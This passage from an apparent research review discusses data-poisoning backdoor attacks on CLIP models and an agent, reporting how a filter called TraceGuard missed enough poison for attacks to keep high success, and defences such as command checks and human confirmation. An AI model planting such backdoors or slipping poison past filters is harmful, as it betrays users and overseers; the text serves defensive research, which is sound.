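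Two further results show how little of its poison an attack may need to keep. Against an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, the filter found 91% of the poison. Deleting only those examples left the attack with a success rate of 79%, while deleting all the poison reduced it to 1.6%. When Li and colleagues varied the amount of BadCLIP++ poison in another experiment, TraceGuard found none of it at any of the four levels tested below 5%, even though it deleted a tenth of the data each time. Yet it found all of that attack's poison in the main experiment, where the reported rates imply that poison made up only about 0.3% of the data. TraceGuard's success evidently depends on the surrounding data as well as on the strength of the attack.

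The argument that an attack must have an effect applies more directly to an agent's actions than to its training data. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the agent has to run a particular command before it can do any harm, whatever the trigger. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking commands before they run, limiting the agent's permissions and asking a person to confirm risky actions. These measures can block an attack that every test of the training data has missed, but they do not identify the documents that caused it.
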